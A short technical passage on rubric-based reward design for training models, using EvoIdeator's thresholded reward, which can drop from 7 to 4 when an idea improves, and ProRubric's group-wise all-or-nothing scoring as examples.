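A badly designed threshold can lower the reward when the output improves. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a model to propose scientific ideas and scores them on five primary and four secondary criteria. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, the reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, the reward is the total number of criteria it meets. An idea that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria gets a reward of 7. Revising it to meet a fourth primary criterion lowers the reward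 to 4.

Developers can combine all-or-nothing scoring with addition. ProRubric requires an answer to meet every criterion within a group, but adds up the results for its two to five groups. Success in one group can still offset failure in another, and the balance between the groups depends on their weights.
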